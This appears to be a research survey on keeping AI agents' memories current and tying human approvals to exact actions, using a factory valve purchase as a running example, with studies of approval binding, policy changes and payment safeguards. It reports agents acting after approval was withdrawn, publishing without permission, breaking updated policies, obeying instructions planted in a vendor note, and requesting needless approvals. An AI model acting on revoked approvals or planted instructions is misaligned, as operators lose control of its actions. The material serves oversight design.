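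Exact matching did worst because it treated "Ebrard" as a new subject and kept the old statement. Systems that matched names only when storing a statement still searched by similarity, so a question with the full name often failed to find a statement with the short one. Applying the same name matching to the question improved results by 12 to 14 percentage points without any extra information.

These scores are still optimistic because the questions always used full names and the matching software had a list of exactly the 468 subjects the questions covered. When Murshed expanded the list to 2,995 names, matching by similar spelling became much less accurate.

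The opposite mistake can destroy a correct fact. If the factory buys two pressure valves from one supplier, a system that treats them as one product would replace the first valve's certificate with the second's. Murshed saw this kind of error in a reconstruction of ERASE, a published method in which a model edits stored facts whenever a new statement arrives. With Qwen2.5 making the edits, the results contained no version of 13.3 per cent of the facts, because the model had deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement didn't mention.

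A purchasing agent can avoid most of this difficulty because products, accounts and certificates have numbers. If the runtime files each reading in the protected fact record under the certificate number, a new reading replaces the right one without any judgement about meaning. *TEPA* (2026) reports a test of simple updates in which replacing the value stored under each key scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for a memory that kept everything. A claim in free text, such as "our valves meet the new standard", has no such number, so a person or a model still has to work out which valves and which standard it refers to.

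### Overwriting a fact or marking it as superseded

Once the runtime detects an update, it can overwrite the old version or keep it and mark it as superseded. Overwriting saves space and ensures that a model can't mistake the old version for the current one. But it also removes the evidence of what information the agent had when it acted.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six memory systems on questions about the past, such as where a user used to live. A system in which a model rewrote old memories answered 42 per cent correctly, while the other five scored at least 95 per cent. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that an early design also lost details when it merged near-duplicates to save space, so it recalled unchanged facts less well than plain retrieval. The final design merges nothing and retires a fact only when a newer one contradicts it.

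Marking outdated facts works only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, records which facts newer ones have replaced, but Murshed found that its default search ignores these records. In a test on 150 facts, the default search ranked the current version first for 34.7 per cent of questions. Changing the search to put valid facts first raised this to 83.3 per cent. A company that buys a memory system should therefore test what it returns after an update, even if the documentation describes a way of retiring old facts.

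A fuller record keeps two timelines. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes valid time, when a fact was true in the world, from transaction time, when the database stored or changed it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends four timestamps for each memory, a start and an end on each timeline. The records for the valve's certificate, issued on 1 March, would look like this after the agent learns of the suspension at 11:05.

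| Status | True from | True until | Recorded at | Superseded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 March | Open | 09:00 | 11:05 |
| Valid | 1 March | 10:45 | 11:05 | Open |
| Suspended | 10:45 | Open | 11:05 | Open |

The agent or an auditor can now look up both the certificate's actual status at 10:50, which was "suspended", and the status in the agent's record at that time, which was "valid". The difference explains how the manager could approve the order in good faith at 11:00, fifteen minutes after the suspension. If the runtime stored only current values, its update would have erased the earlier "valid" entry. *TOKI* (2026) provides queries that specify a time on each timeline, building on a feature that has been in the SQL database standard since 2011.

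Two timelines also help when updates arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the supplier writes an email at 10:30 confirming that the certificate is valid, but the agent receives it at 11:10. A system that always keeps the latest arrival would replace "suspended" with "valid". With both times, the runtime can determine that the email describes the situation before the suspension. In Murshed's tests, when statements arrived in random order with correct dates, overwriting by exact name fell from 97.2 to 47.2 per cent correct first results, while date sorting was unaffected. When the dates were wrong but the order of arrival was right, date sorting fell from 92.5 to 48.4 per cent and overwriting was unaffected.

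The valid time is often only an estimate, because the bitemporal memory store typically uses the date of the conversation in which a fact came up. Unless the register gives the time of the suspension, the agent would record it as starting at 11:05, when the agent found it, and would wrongly treat the previous twenty minutes as valid.

### When new information doesn't mention the old

A system can't find every outdated memory using names and dates, because a new fact can make an old one obsolete without referring to it. *STALE*, published in May 2026, tests such cases with 400 scenarios hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work and, months later, says they have broken a leg. In another, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland.

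The researchers used three types of question for each scenario. One was direct, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumed the old fact, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request for a commuting plan that mentioned neither the bike nor the leg. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the nine models that read the whole history, answering 55.2 per cent of questions correctly overall.

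| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information about the same thing (a new home) | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| New information about something related (a broken leg) | 69% | 14% | 55% |

The model usually identified a fact as out of date when asked, but it often went along with a request that assumed the fact was still true. A plan step such as "pay for the certified valve" puts an agent in a similar position if the valve is no longer certified, because the instruction assumes that it is.

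Better search alone wouldn't stop agents from relying on outdated facts. The study examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems it tested, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. For requests that assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5 per cent of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99 per cent of those cases. The problem began when the new information arrived, because LightMem found the related old memory in 60.5 per cent of cases but marked only 3.3 per cent of those memories as needing an update.

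The researchers' own system, CUPMem, checks old memories as soon as new information arrives. It looks for memories that the change could affect, including ones on related topics, then keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks its current value as unknown. With the same model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. CUPMem was good at rejecting outdated assumptions, but it handled only 32 to 43 per cent of the ordinary requests correctly.

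Some of the benchmark's scenarios depend on a debatable inference. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. An agent should ask the user before changing a delivery address on evidence like this.

Later scores are hard to compare because researchers changed the test. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the scenarios about related facts and turned them into stories in which an agent leaves a team, its colleagues change the plans, and it returns with old memories. Its method checks those memories against everything that changed during the absence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 per cent with a simple baseline and 88.8 with TRACE, while Qwen3.5 122B rose from 28.3 to 52.3 per cent. In a smaller test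 with Qwen, CUPMem scored 80.6 per cent and TRACE 58.9, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports only 51.7 per cent for its own version of CUPMem, with a different model and measure. These studies didn't use the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Each found that software which compares old memories with new information helps, although how much depends heavily on the model.

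### Conclusions that lose their support

An agent also stores conclusions, plans and drafts based on earlier facts, and these can remain in memory unchanged after the facts are updated. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that Zep, the memory system built on Graphiti, can invalidate a project's old deadline without updating the meetings and staff assignments that depended on it.

Jon Doyle described a general solution, the truth maintenance system, in 1979. It stores each belief with its justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" as long as at least one justification holds, and "out" otherwise. When a premise goes out, the system follows recorded links, as MemTX does, to find every belief that relied on it, and labels "out" any that have no valid justification left.

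PACMI, built by Wang, Liu and colleagues, applies this idea to memories in ordinary language. It never deletes a record's text, but gives each record one of four states instead of "in" or "out". An active record can support current decisions, and one that needs verification may be used only with caution. A superseded record contains a value that newer evidence has replaced, and a historical-only record is kept mainly for questions about the past.

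Suppose the agent has also drafted a safety report that includes the sentence "The new valve is certified to the required standard." The suspension would then spread as follows.

| Record | What it rests on | State after the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate is valid | The register at 09:00 | Superseded |
| The valve complies with the factory's rules | The valid certificate | Needs verification |
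| The sentence in the draft report | The valve's compliance | Historical only |
| The supplier's account ends in 4417 | The accounts system and the contract | Active |

The runtime removes the sentence from the draft but keeps it in the log, then rechecks whether the valve complies. If the factory's rules require a certificate in force, the valve doesn't comply, and the agent has to look for another. If the rules also accept a certificate from a second body, and the valve has one, it still complies, and the agent can write a new sentence citing that certificate. The account record stays active because it never depended on the withdrawn certificate, even though both concern the same supplier. This chain can't establish whether the account record itself is accurate.

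In a test with 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. All of that difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, which PACMI uses an extra model call to detect. Following the links mattered less. PACMI made 11 errors without it, and that increase could be due to chance. Following the links might help more with a larger memory, because each case had only six older memories and the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, and every case had the same two-step chain.

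Finding the links between premises and conclusions is harder. StateGraph, the later system of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, has a model propose links, then checks whether each conclusion would still hold if its premise were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. The dependency is strict if the conclusion would fail, and weak if the premise only adds support. Losing a weak dependency makes the conclusion uncertain at most. Before retiring a conclusion, StateGraph also looks for other supporting evidence.

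On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, StateGraph scored 79.5 per cent on a measure that counts both missed and unnecessary revisions, compared with 64.3 for CUPMem. The gap was widest for chains of three or more steps, where StateGraph scored 75.1 and CUPMem 49.1. Without the test of each link, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 19.0 per cent of sound conclusions, up from 5.2. But its search for possible links found only 62.5 per cent of the real ones, and the same model proposed and checked them, so it could repeat its own mistakes when checking. The runtime can avoid having to reconstruct links by recording each one when the agent draws the conclusion, as ATR does for decisions.

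Withdrawing a conclusion is also easier than replacing it. *MemShift* (2026) points out that databases and software build tools benefit from this kind of tracking because they can rebuild a result exactly. If the valve's price changes to €510, the runtime can recalculate the total with tax as €612. But a language model writes the new paragraph for the safety report and may introduce a new error, so the runtime has to check the paragraph's claims like those in any other draft. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a record of any check left unfinished because the register is unavailable, so that the runtime returns to it in a later update.

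None of this starts until the new evidence reaches the agent. Ren and Zhang observe that when a source changes silently, systems such as PACMI receive no signal, so every record in the chain stays active. They instead store each answer with the smallest set of premises it depends on and check those premises when the agent is about to reuse the answer, taking into account whether recomputing it would take less work. The factory would therefore reread the register before sending the safety report as well as before paying. If the runtime has recorded which claims in the report depend on the certificate, that one reading checks them all.

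## How can an approval be tied to exactly what will be done?

An agent can have every fact right and still do something that nobody approved. The manager approves the valve order at 11:00. Before the payment goes out at 11:05, the runtime has to confirm that it is the payment the manager saw and that the reasons for approving it still hold.

### How approval and action come apart

The wording of an action can change after someone approves it. For example, a LangGraph step that restarts once the manager answers may draft a second order without delivery. The wording can stay the same while its target changes, as when somebody approves "run deploy.sh" and another program then rewrites the script. The action and its target can also stay the same while the circumstances change, as when the manager withdraws the approval at 11:03 or the factory bans the supplier.

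*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which three agent products took actions their approvals didn't cover. In 12 of them, the product did more than the user had approved even though nothing had changed since the approval, for instance because the screen left out part of a command. In the other five, the approval remained usable after a change such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is.

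Agents often miss such changes. Santos-Grueiro told five models that they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. When the agents were not notified, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent could not have found out. When the service announced that the approval or condition had changed, the counts fell to 1 and 0. But an approval can also lapse after the agent last checks, so the software that carries out the action has to check the approval itself.

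### Binding an approval, step by step

For the valve, the runtime could bind the approval as follows.

1. The runtime puts the action in a standard form. It replaces names such as "the supplier" with the values they stand for, and writes every field in a fixed order and format. Otherwise "€576" and "576.00 EUR" would look like different payments.
2. Ordinary software builds the approval screen from those same fields. The model may add an explanation, but the manager approves the fields.
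3. The runtime computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one digit of the form changes. It stores the hash and the form with the manager's name, the policy version and the premises, where the agent can't edit them.
4. The approval allows one payment before noon. The single use prevents a retry from paying twice, and the expiry limits how long the manager's judgement can age.
5. At the commit point, the runtime puts the outgoing request into the standard form and compares its hash with the stored one. It also checks that the approval is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn. Then it marks the approval as used and sends that same request.

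A matching hash doesn't show that the facts behind the approval are still true. If the supplier raises the price to €510 after the approval, the agent's request still lists €576 and the hash still matches. The runtime therefore has to check the price, the certificate and any other outside condition separately.

All these checks must also apply to the same approval. Suppose one approval, still live, covers a payment to the account ending in 4417, and a second, for the new account ending in 9052, has been withdrawn. A runtime that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval naming 9052 would find both, even though no live approval covers 9052.

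Programmers already use this kind of binding when they review code. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option that records the exact changes a reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if those changes later differ. In 2023, GitHub extended the option to cover changes to the code a proposal is based on, though most such changes leave the approval in place if they add nothing new (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*). The same update stopped GitHub from counting approvals of separate proposals together. The Open Source Security Foundation recommends the dismissal option in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, because without it a developer can alter code after a reviewer approves it.

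Agent products vary more. The table draws on Santos-Grueiro's tests and on a comparison of product documentation by Majid (2026), in *HGC*.

| Product or design | What one approval covers | What happens at execution |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain's approval step | The pending call in the same position in the list | Runs without rereading the approval or outside facts |
| OpenHands SDK | Every pending action | Runs without rereading the approval or outside facts |
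| OpenAI Agents SDK | One call with particular arguments | Looks up the decision for that call and those arguments |
| OpenAI Codex | One command, or a category of commands for a session | Applies the approval policy alongside a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach |
| Microsoft's ADR 0030, a design document | The hash of one exact action, with policy version and expiry | Checks the approval again and, where required, allows one use |

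An approval can therefore cover one payment in one product and a whole session of similar commands in another. A company that changes products shouldn't carry its approvals over unchanged.

### A command and the values behind it

Hashing a command doesn't help if its text leaves out important details, as `./reset_db.sh` did in Rapoport's database wipe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` allows any code in the script.

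The runtime should work out what a command refers to before it asks for approval. For the cleanup script, the approver needs to see the database's address and whether it is a test or production system. The runtime must then pass that address to the script as a fixed value, because a script that looks up the address again could reach a different database. The runtime should also hash the script's contents.

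The effects of some commands are hard to predict without running them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that runs the command first, then gives the approver, another language model, the command and a report of its effects. If the approver allows it, the system keeps the state the command has already produced rather than running it again, which could give a different result. This suits file edits, which the runtime can discard if the command is rejected, but not payments or emails.

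Even a fully described action can be wrong because of what came before it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the request looks routine, so the user can't tell from it that sending the file would break the totals-only limit. The paper proposes that the approval screen show the combined effect of the workflow next to the user's original instruction.

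### Guarded Commits

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, make human approval something that software checks before any irreversible action. A ledger, to which the system can add entries but not change them, stores each decision with the evidence the reviewer saw. A separate program called the adapter holds the only credential for the action, such as the token that merges code. If the agent held that credential too, it could skip the check. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

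- The path the workflow actually took includes the required kind of approval. An approval on one branch of a plan doesn't count on another.
- The decision used the policy version and ledger contents that the system fixed when the transaction started.
- The content that the adapter is about to publish, merge or submit has the hash recorded with the approval.
- If the decision reuses an earlier one or comes from an automatic rule, it passes further checks.

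Reviewers often correct a draft instead of accepting it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, for example, lets users approve, edit or reject an action. When a reviewer edits a draft, Guarded Commits records separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result. Ordinary software applies the edit, and the adapter accepts only that result. If the model rewrote the draft to apply the edit, it could make other changes that the reviewer never saw.

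The system can reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the new situation exactly matches the old one when both are written in standard form, and the reviewer's authority is still current. For each reuse, the system writes a new ledger entry that must trace back to an original decision by a person or by an automatic rule that the policy allows. If the match is not exact, the system sends the case to a person.

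To estimate how much work this would save, Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of past decisions.

| | Agents' code changes | Wikimedia translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided through reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Records where the reused decision differed from the person's | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |

Reusing decisions saved almost nothing for code, where exact repeats are rare. It saved a great deal for writing suggestions, but about 38 per cent of the reused decisions differed from the person's own decision, compared with about 32 per cent for translations. One likely reason is that the standard form left out relevant information. For translations, it contained the source passage and the two languages but not the machine's draft, so an approval of one draft could be reused for a different one.

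An automatic rule did worse. It let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review if they passed terminology and structure checks, and roughly 63 per cent of its additional decisions differed from the recorded ones. A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since a translator may polish a sentence that was already acceptable. The ledger made it easy to trace the disagreements to that rule.

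The replay provides little evidence about whether the design would stop an unapproved action. No agent tried to get past the adapter, and the researchers did not compare the design with a working approval system. The records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, and the researchers assigned the policy versions themselves. The replay reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 records that included the content, but this confirms only that the system can reconstruct what it stored. The check on approval paths classified 999 plans correctly, but all were synthetic.

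### Invoice 4711

An approved action can also do more than its request describes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a runtime that compares the changes an action makes with the changes the application approved. In the paper's example, an agent asks to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and the application approves only that change. Three things can then go wrong.

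If the company blocks the vendor after the approval, the hash still matches because the request hasn't changed. EffectMatch also ties the approval to the current state of the task, one execution and an expiry time. The block therefore invalidates the approval, but only if the application counts the vendor's status as part of that state.

The database may add a notification that nobody approved. Databases can contain triggers, rules that make further changes automatically, and here a trigger inserts a notification whenever an invoice changes. The update still returns success. EffectMatch runs the update in a transaction and lists every change before deciding whether to commit. It finds two changes, but the application approved only one, so it discards both and the invoice stays pending.

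An agent may send a payment request and never receive the reply. The payment may have gone through, and no database transaction can undo it. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends the request, so a retry can't use it again. It then records the outcome as uncertain and holds any step that depends on the payment until somebody resolves the uncertainty. Majid's proposal, the Host Governance Contract, also holds other actions that could duplicate the uncertain one, because a replacement agent could otherwise place the same order under a new identifier. The proposal is still a design, with no implementation or measurements.

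Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, for which they specified the correct outcome before running anything. They tested each task with four faults: a missing change, a repeated change, a wrong value and an extra change. Of the 48 combinations of task and fault, 39 produced a wrong result, and EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs. In the other nine, the repeated change made no difference to the result, and EffectMatch accepted them. A workflow that cancelled only when a tool reported an error accepted every wrong result and blocked 12 of the 27 harmless runs.

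On a broader set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch accepted all 618 correct runs and none of the wrong results. The error-based workflow threw away 21 correct runs in which the agent had recovered from an earlier tool error. But the "approved outcome" for these tasks was the saved result of an earlier correct run, so EffectMatch had the right answer to compare against. A company has to write down the permitted outcome before it knows the result, and the tests don't measure how hard that is.

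In a separate test, the researchers presented approvals that belonged to a different execution. The results were correct, so comparing outcomes couldn't reveal the problem. EffectMatch rejected all 45 runs across the business and database tasks. When the researchers removed the requirement that an approval match one execution, all 45 went through. On local business tasks, the runtime added about a millisecond to the typical run.

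### Which version of the policy should decide?

Suppose the factory decides at 10:30 that any payment above €500 needs two signatures. The valve order began at 09:00 under the old policy, and one manager approves it at 11:00. Under Guarded Commits, the €576 payment can go ahead because the system keeps the policy that applied when the transaction started. Majid's design and *When AI Agents Commit* apply the policy in force at the commit point, so the payment has to wait for a second signature.

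Fixing the policy at the start keeps the plan, the reviewer's decision and any reused approval under the same version, much as SemIso's strictest level does for a whole workflow. An auditor can later reconstruct the decision as it was made, and long tasks don't have to restart whenever somebody edits a rule, even an unrelated one.

The case for applying the current policy is that companies often change rules because they have discovered a danger, such as a fraudulent supplier. In *When AI Agents Commit*, the runtime keeps the earlier policy as a record of what the agent saw while working, but judges the proposal by the current policy. If the current policy requires another approval, the runtime rejects the proposal and the agent has to prepare it again.

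The figures a rule depends on can also change while a manager decides, even if the rule itself doesn't. For example, another purchase might use up a shared budget. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, either reserves the money in the meantime or checks the budget again after the decision.

In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), researchers changed a policy while agents were working. Agents that acted on a saved copy broke the current policy in 120 of 240 trials. Rereading the policy before preparing the action cut the violations to 1, and the agents completed all 120 actions that the new policy allowed. Blocking proposals based on the old policy was safe, but the agents then completed none of those 120 actions, so a blocked agent needs a chance to plan again. Because the researchers chose the policy changes, the 50 per cent rate doesn't predict how often agents would break policy in a company.

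Santos-Grueiro found that capable agents can often recover in this way. Three models fixed bugs and prepared to publish the code, and the owner then withdrew permission to publish it to the live system. All 12 runs published there without permission when the publishing service checked only whether the live code had changed, but none did when it also checked the permission. With both checks, the agent in 11 of 12 runs published instead to a test system, for which it had separate permission and instructions.

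For irreversible actions, the current policy is the better choice, and the runtime can still store the earlier version for auditors. A company that wants to exempt orders already under way can say so in the new policy, for example "orders begun before 10:30 need one signature". The exemption then applies only where the company intended it, so an order to a newly banned supplier would still stop.

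### The cost of asking again

Each condition attached to an approval may require the agent to ask the manager again. If every answer takes two hours, the approval names an exact price, and the price changes at random at an average rate λ, the agent should expect to make e^(λ × 2 hours) requests to get an approval that is still valid when it arrives. That is 1.09 requests if the price changes once a day on average, and 7.4 requests, or about 15 hours of waiting, if it changes once an hour. In the hourly case, approving a price range that covers two-thirds of the changes reduces the expected number of requests to about 1.9.

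Approvals can also be tied to more than they need. An approval that depends on a whole record's version number has the same weakness as a version check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models had approval for two changes to the same support ticket, but the first change gave the ticket a new version number, which blocked the second. In a separate test, approvals that depended only on the facts relevant to each action allowed all nine harmless changes that a single counter for the whole service would have blocked.

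Asking for approval too often makes each answer less reliable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. It also cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users both approved actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often, so some may have been supervising in another way. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which notes that those users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

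A run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a person trusts the agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, the approvals may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A runtime that stops asking after twenty approvals in a row could be relying on approvals the person gave only because they were tired.

Standing rules, such as "pay this supplier up to €500 without asking", reduce approval prompts. But a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, citing earlier research. The supplier rule needs its own premises, such as a valid certificate and an unchanged account number, which the runtime can check without involving anyone.

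Some approval requests are unnecessary. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the agents' prompt included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval", which they sometimes applied to actions that needed none. A revised prompt cut unnecessary requests from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs. Requests for actions that did need approval hardly changed, from 1,030 to 1,015, and unauthorized actions didn't increase significantly.

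When the runtime has to request approval again, it can show the manager what has changed since the last one. A message such as "Price up from €480 to €510, everything else the same" takes a few seconds to read, and the manager is less likely to miss the change there than in a second copy of the whole order. The new approval still has to cover the complete action, with a new hash and a new expiry time.

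## How do payment and shopping systems fix prices and recipients?

The runtime can tie the manager's approval to €576 and the account ending in 4417, but it can't stop the supplier from raising its price or a fraudster from editing the supplier's record. For stronger protection, the factory needs sellers, banks and payment processors to enforce the same limits.

### Wrong prices in shopping answers

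Several studies from autumn 2026 tested the prices that AI assistants give shoppers. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) covers the best known, by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. Product.ai asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about goods such as laptops and mattresses, repeating each question five times. Of the 913 price answers it could verify, 85 per cent matched the current listed price. The wrong prices were off by a median of $300.

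Product.ai found that 86 per cent of the questions produced a repeatable contradiction on some checkable detail. Each question had about 40 answers in which a contradiction could appear, so most individual answers could still have been right. The 86 per cent figure is the study's most quoted and is easy to misread. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reports it under a headline that the assistants are wrong 86 per cent of the time.

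Neither figure shows how many prices were out of date. Product.ai's conflicts include old products presented as current, but the reported totals don't separate stale prices from invented ones. Cawley quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". Ordinary price changes would usually produce many small errors, so some of the large ones may come from a different model or size, or from an expired sale.

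A study by BeSeenByAI comes closer to measuring how often assistants invent prices. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that the company found 136 websites that showed no prices and asked three assistants what each brand cost. About 78.5 per cent of the answers gave a price anyway. Some of those prices may have come from review sites rather than being invented, because the assistants were searching the web and about a third of the answers didn't cite the brand's own site.

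The assistants gave different prices for 38 of the sites, or 39.2 per cent of those where the answers could be compared. The researchers checked all 38 by hand:

| Cause of the mismatch | Cases |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Effectively the same figure | 4 |
| The researchers' own data error | 1 |

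Only 16 of the 38 were clearly wrong prices or wrong companies, which is about one in six of the comparable sites. The check would have missed any wrong price that the assistants agreed on. It also has no category for outdated prices, though the company's co-founder says old pages are one source of error.

Researchers need dated copies of a seller's page to tell a stale price from an invented one. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) compared AI answers about business software with copies of the vendors' pricing pages from the same morning, 1 December. Eight of 17 usable answers contained an amount that wasn't on the page. AIBuilder Marketplace notes that such an amount may still be correct, for instance if it comes from another region or converts an annual price to a monthly one. Comparing the answers with earlier copies could show which of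 the missing amounts had once been on the page.

Price differences between two services are even harder to interpret. A Productrise study, reported by PPC Land, found that Google's AI Mode and its ordinary search showed different prices for the same product 38.1 per cent of the time. Either price could have been stale, or the two services could have been showing different sellers.

Product.ai, BeSeenByAI and AIBuilder Marketplace all have a commercial interest in the subject, and they tested answers to questions rather than completed purchases. Their results still give a purchasing agent good reason to treat a price from another assistant as unconfirmed and to rely on the seller's own checkout for the price it pays.

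### Quotes, reservations and limits

A seller can fix the price with a quote that stays open until a stated time. The law that governs the sale determines whether the seller can withdraw the quote early. Under the UN convention on international sales of goods, a seller can't revoke an offer that indicates it is irrevocable, for example by setting a fixed time for acceptance. English law generally lets a seller withdraw an offer before the buyer accepts it, even if the seller promised to keep it open, unless the buyer gave something in return for that promise. The factory therefore needs a quote that is binding under the relevant law, and the runtime should store the quote's reference number and expiry with the price.

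A reservation sets goods aside for the buyer, much like a lease on a database record, but it may not fix the price. An airline, for example, can hold a seat for longer than it guarantees the fare, so the runtime has to store separate expiry times for the seat and the fare.

If the seller won't guarantee a price, the buyer can set a maximum price or a tolerance around the price it saw. The price can still change, but the purchase stops if it moves past the limit. Decentralized exchanges, which trade cryptocurrencies through programs on a blockchain, build this kind of limit into each trade. The trader submits the smallest amount it will accept in return, usually with a deadline. The program then does a conditional write, comparing the result with that minimum and completing or canceling the whole trade in one operation.

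For the valve, the tools work as follows if the supplier first offers a price of €480.

| Tool | Who has to cooperate | If the listed price rises to €489 | If it rises to €495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding quote for €480 | Supplier | Factory pays €480 | Factory pays €480 |
| Reservation that includes the price | Supplier | Factory pays €480 and the valve is still available | Same |
| Maximum price of €490 | Whoever takes the payment | Factory pays €489 | Purchase stops |
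| Tolerance of 2 per cent | Whoever carries out the purchase | Factory pays €489 | Purchase stops |

A limit can also cost the buyer money if others learn it. On a decentralized exchange, a trader who sees a large order waiting can buy first, pushing the price up towards the order's limit, and then sell at a profit. A supplier that knows the factory will accept €489.60 has less reason to charge €480.

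### A worked example with a 2 per cent tolerance

Suppose the manager approves the valve at €480 excluding tax, with a tolerance of 2 per cent, so the limit is €489.60. At 10:10 the supplier raises the price to €489. This is within the limit, so the plan remains valid. At 11:00 the price rises to €495, which is above the limit, so the runtime stops the purchase and refers it to the manager.

This works only if the runtime keeps calculating the limit from the approved €480, though it can also store each new reading. If it had replaced the approved price with €489 after the first rise, the new limit would have been €498.78, and it would have accepted €495. Ten successive rises of 2 per cent, each allowed on its own, would take the price 22 per cent above what the manager approved.

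The limit should also apply to the final total. If the valve's price stays at €480 but the supplier adds €20 for delivery, a check on the unit price alone misses the increase. With tax at 20 per cent and no other charges, the limit on the total is €587.52. The purchase passes at a unit price of €489 (€586.80 in total) and fails at €495 (€594 in total).

A lower limit is useful too, because a price of €48 is more likely to indicate a typing error, a spare part or a fraud than a bargain.

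### Tying a payment to an amount and a recipient

European payment rules guard against changes to the recipient as well as the amount. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, payers must prove their identity in two independent ways for most online payments, for example with a phone and a fingerprint. For these remote payments, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also requires dynamic linking, which means that the payer must see the amount and the recipient, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

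Suppose the manager authenticates a payment of €576 to the account ending in 4417. If the agent then changes the amount to €587 or the recipient to the account ending in 9052, the bank must refuse the old code, and the manager has to authenticate again. The regulation also allows a kind of ceiling when the final amount isn't yet known. The payer agrees to have a set sum blocked on a card, and the code is specific to that sum.

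Not every payment by an agent gets this protection. Banks may skip the authentication for some small payments, for payees on the payer's trusted list and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. A factory's automated payments might fall under another exemption, for dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators accept as equally secure. The factory's bank can confirm which rule applies. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace the directive's rules.

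Dynamic linking preserves the payee that the payer agreed to, even if that payee is wrong. If a fraudster edits the supplier's record before the manager authenticates, the code will be valid for the fraudster's account. A second European rule, the Instant Payments Regulation, can help detect this. Since 9 October 2025, it has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number, free of charge, before the payer authorizes a euro transfer. For companies, some banks can compare a tax number or another official identifier instead of the name.

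The name check may return a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check wasn't possible. For a close match, the bank shows the name on the account so that the payer can recognize an abbreviation or a typing error. The payer may go ahead whatever the result. Leaving that choice to a language model is risky, because the model could treat the warning as a routine step and continue. The runtime should hold the payment unless the result is a match, and a person can then decide whether a close match is harmless.

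A name match shows only that the account belongs to somebody with that name. A fraudster may have registered a company with a similar name, so the factory should still confirm a new account number by phone. Companies can also opt out of the name check when they submit many payments as a batch. An agent that pays invoices in batches would then lose this protection, and nothing in the individual payments would show that the check was skipped.

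### How Google's protocol carries an instruction

Dynamic linking covers the amount and the payee, but not what the payer is buying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers the items in the basket. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate authorizes a particular basket, and the payment mandate authorizes a particular payment for it.

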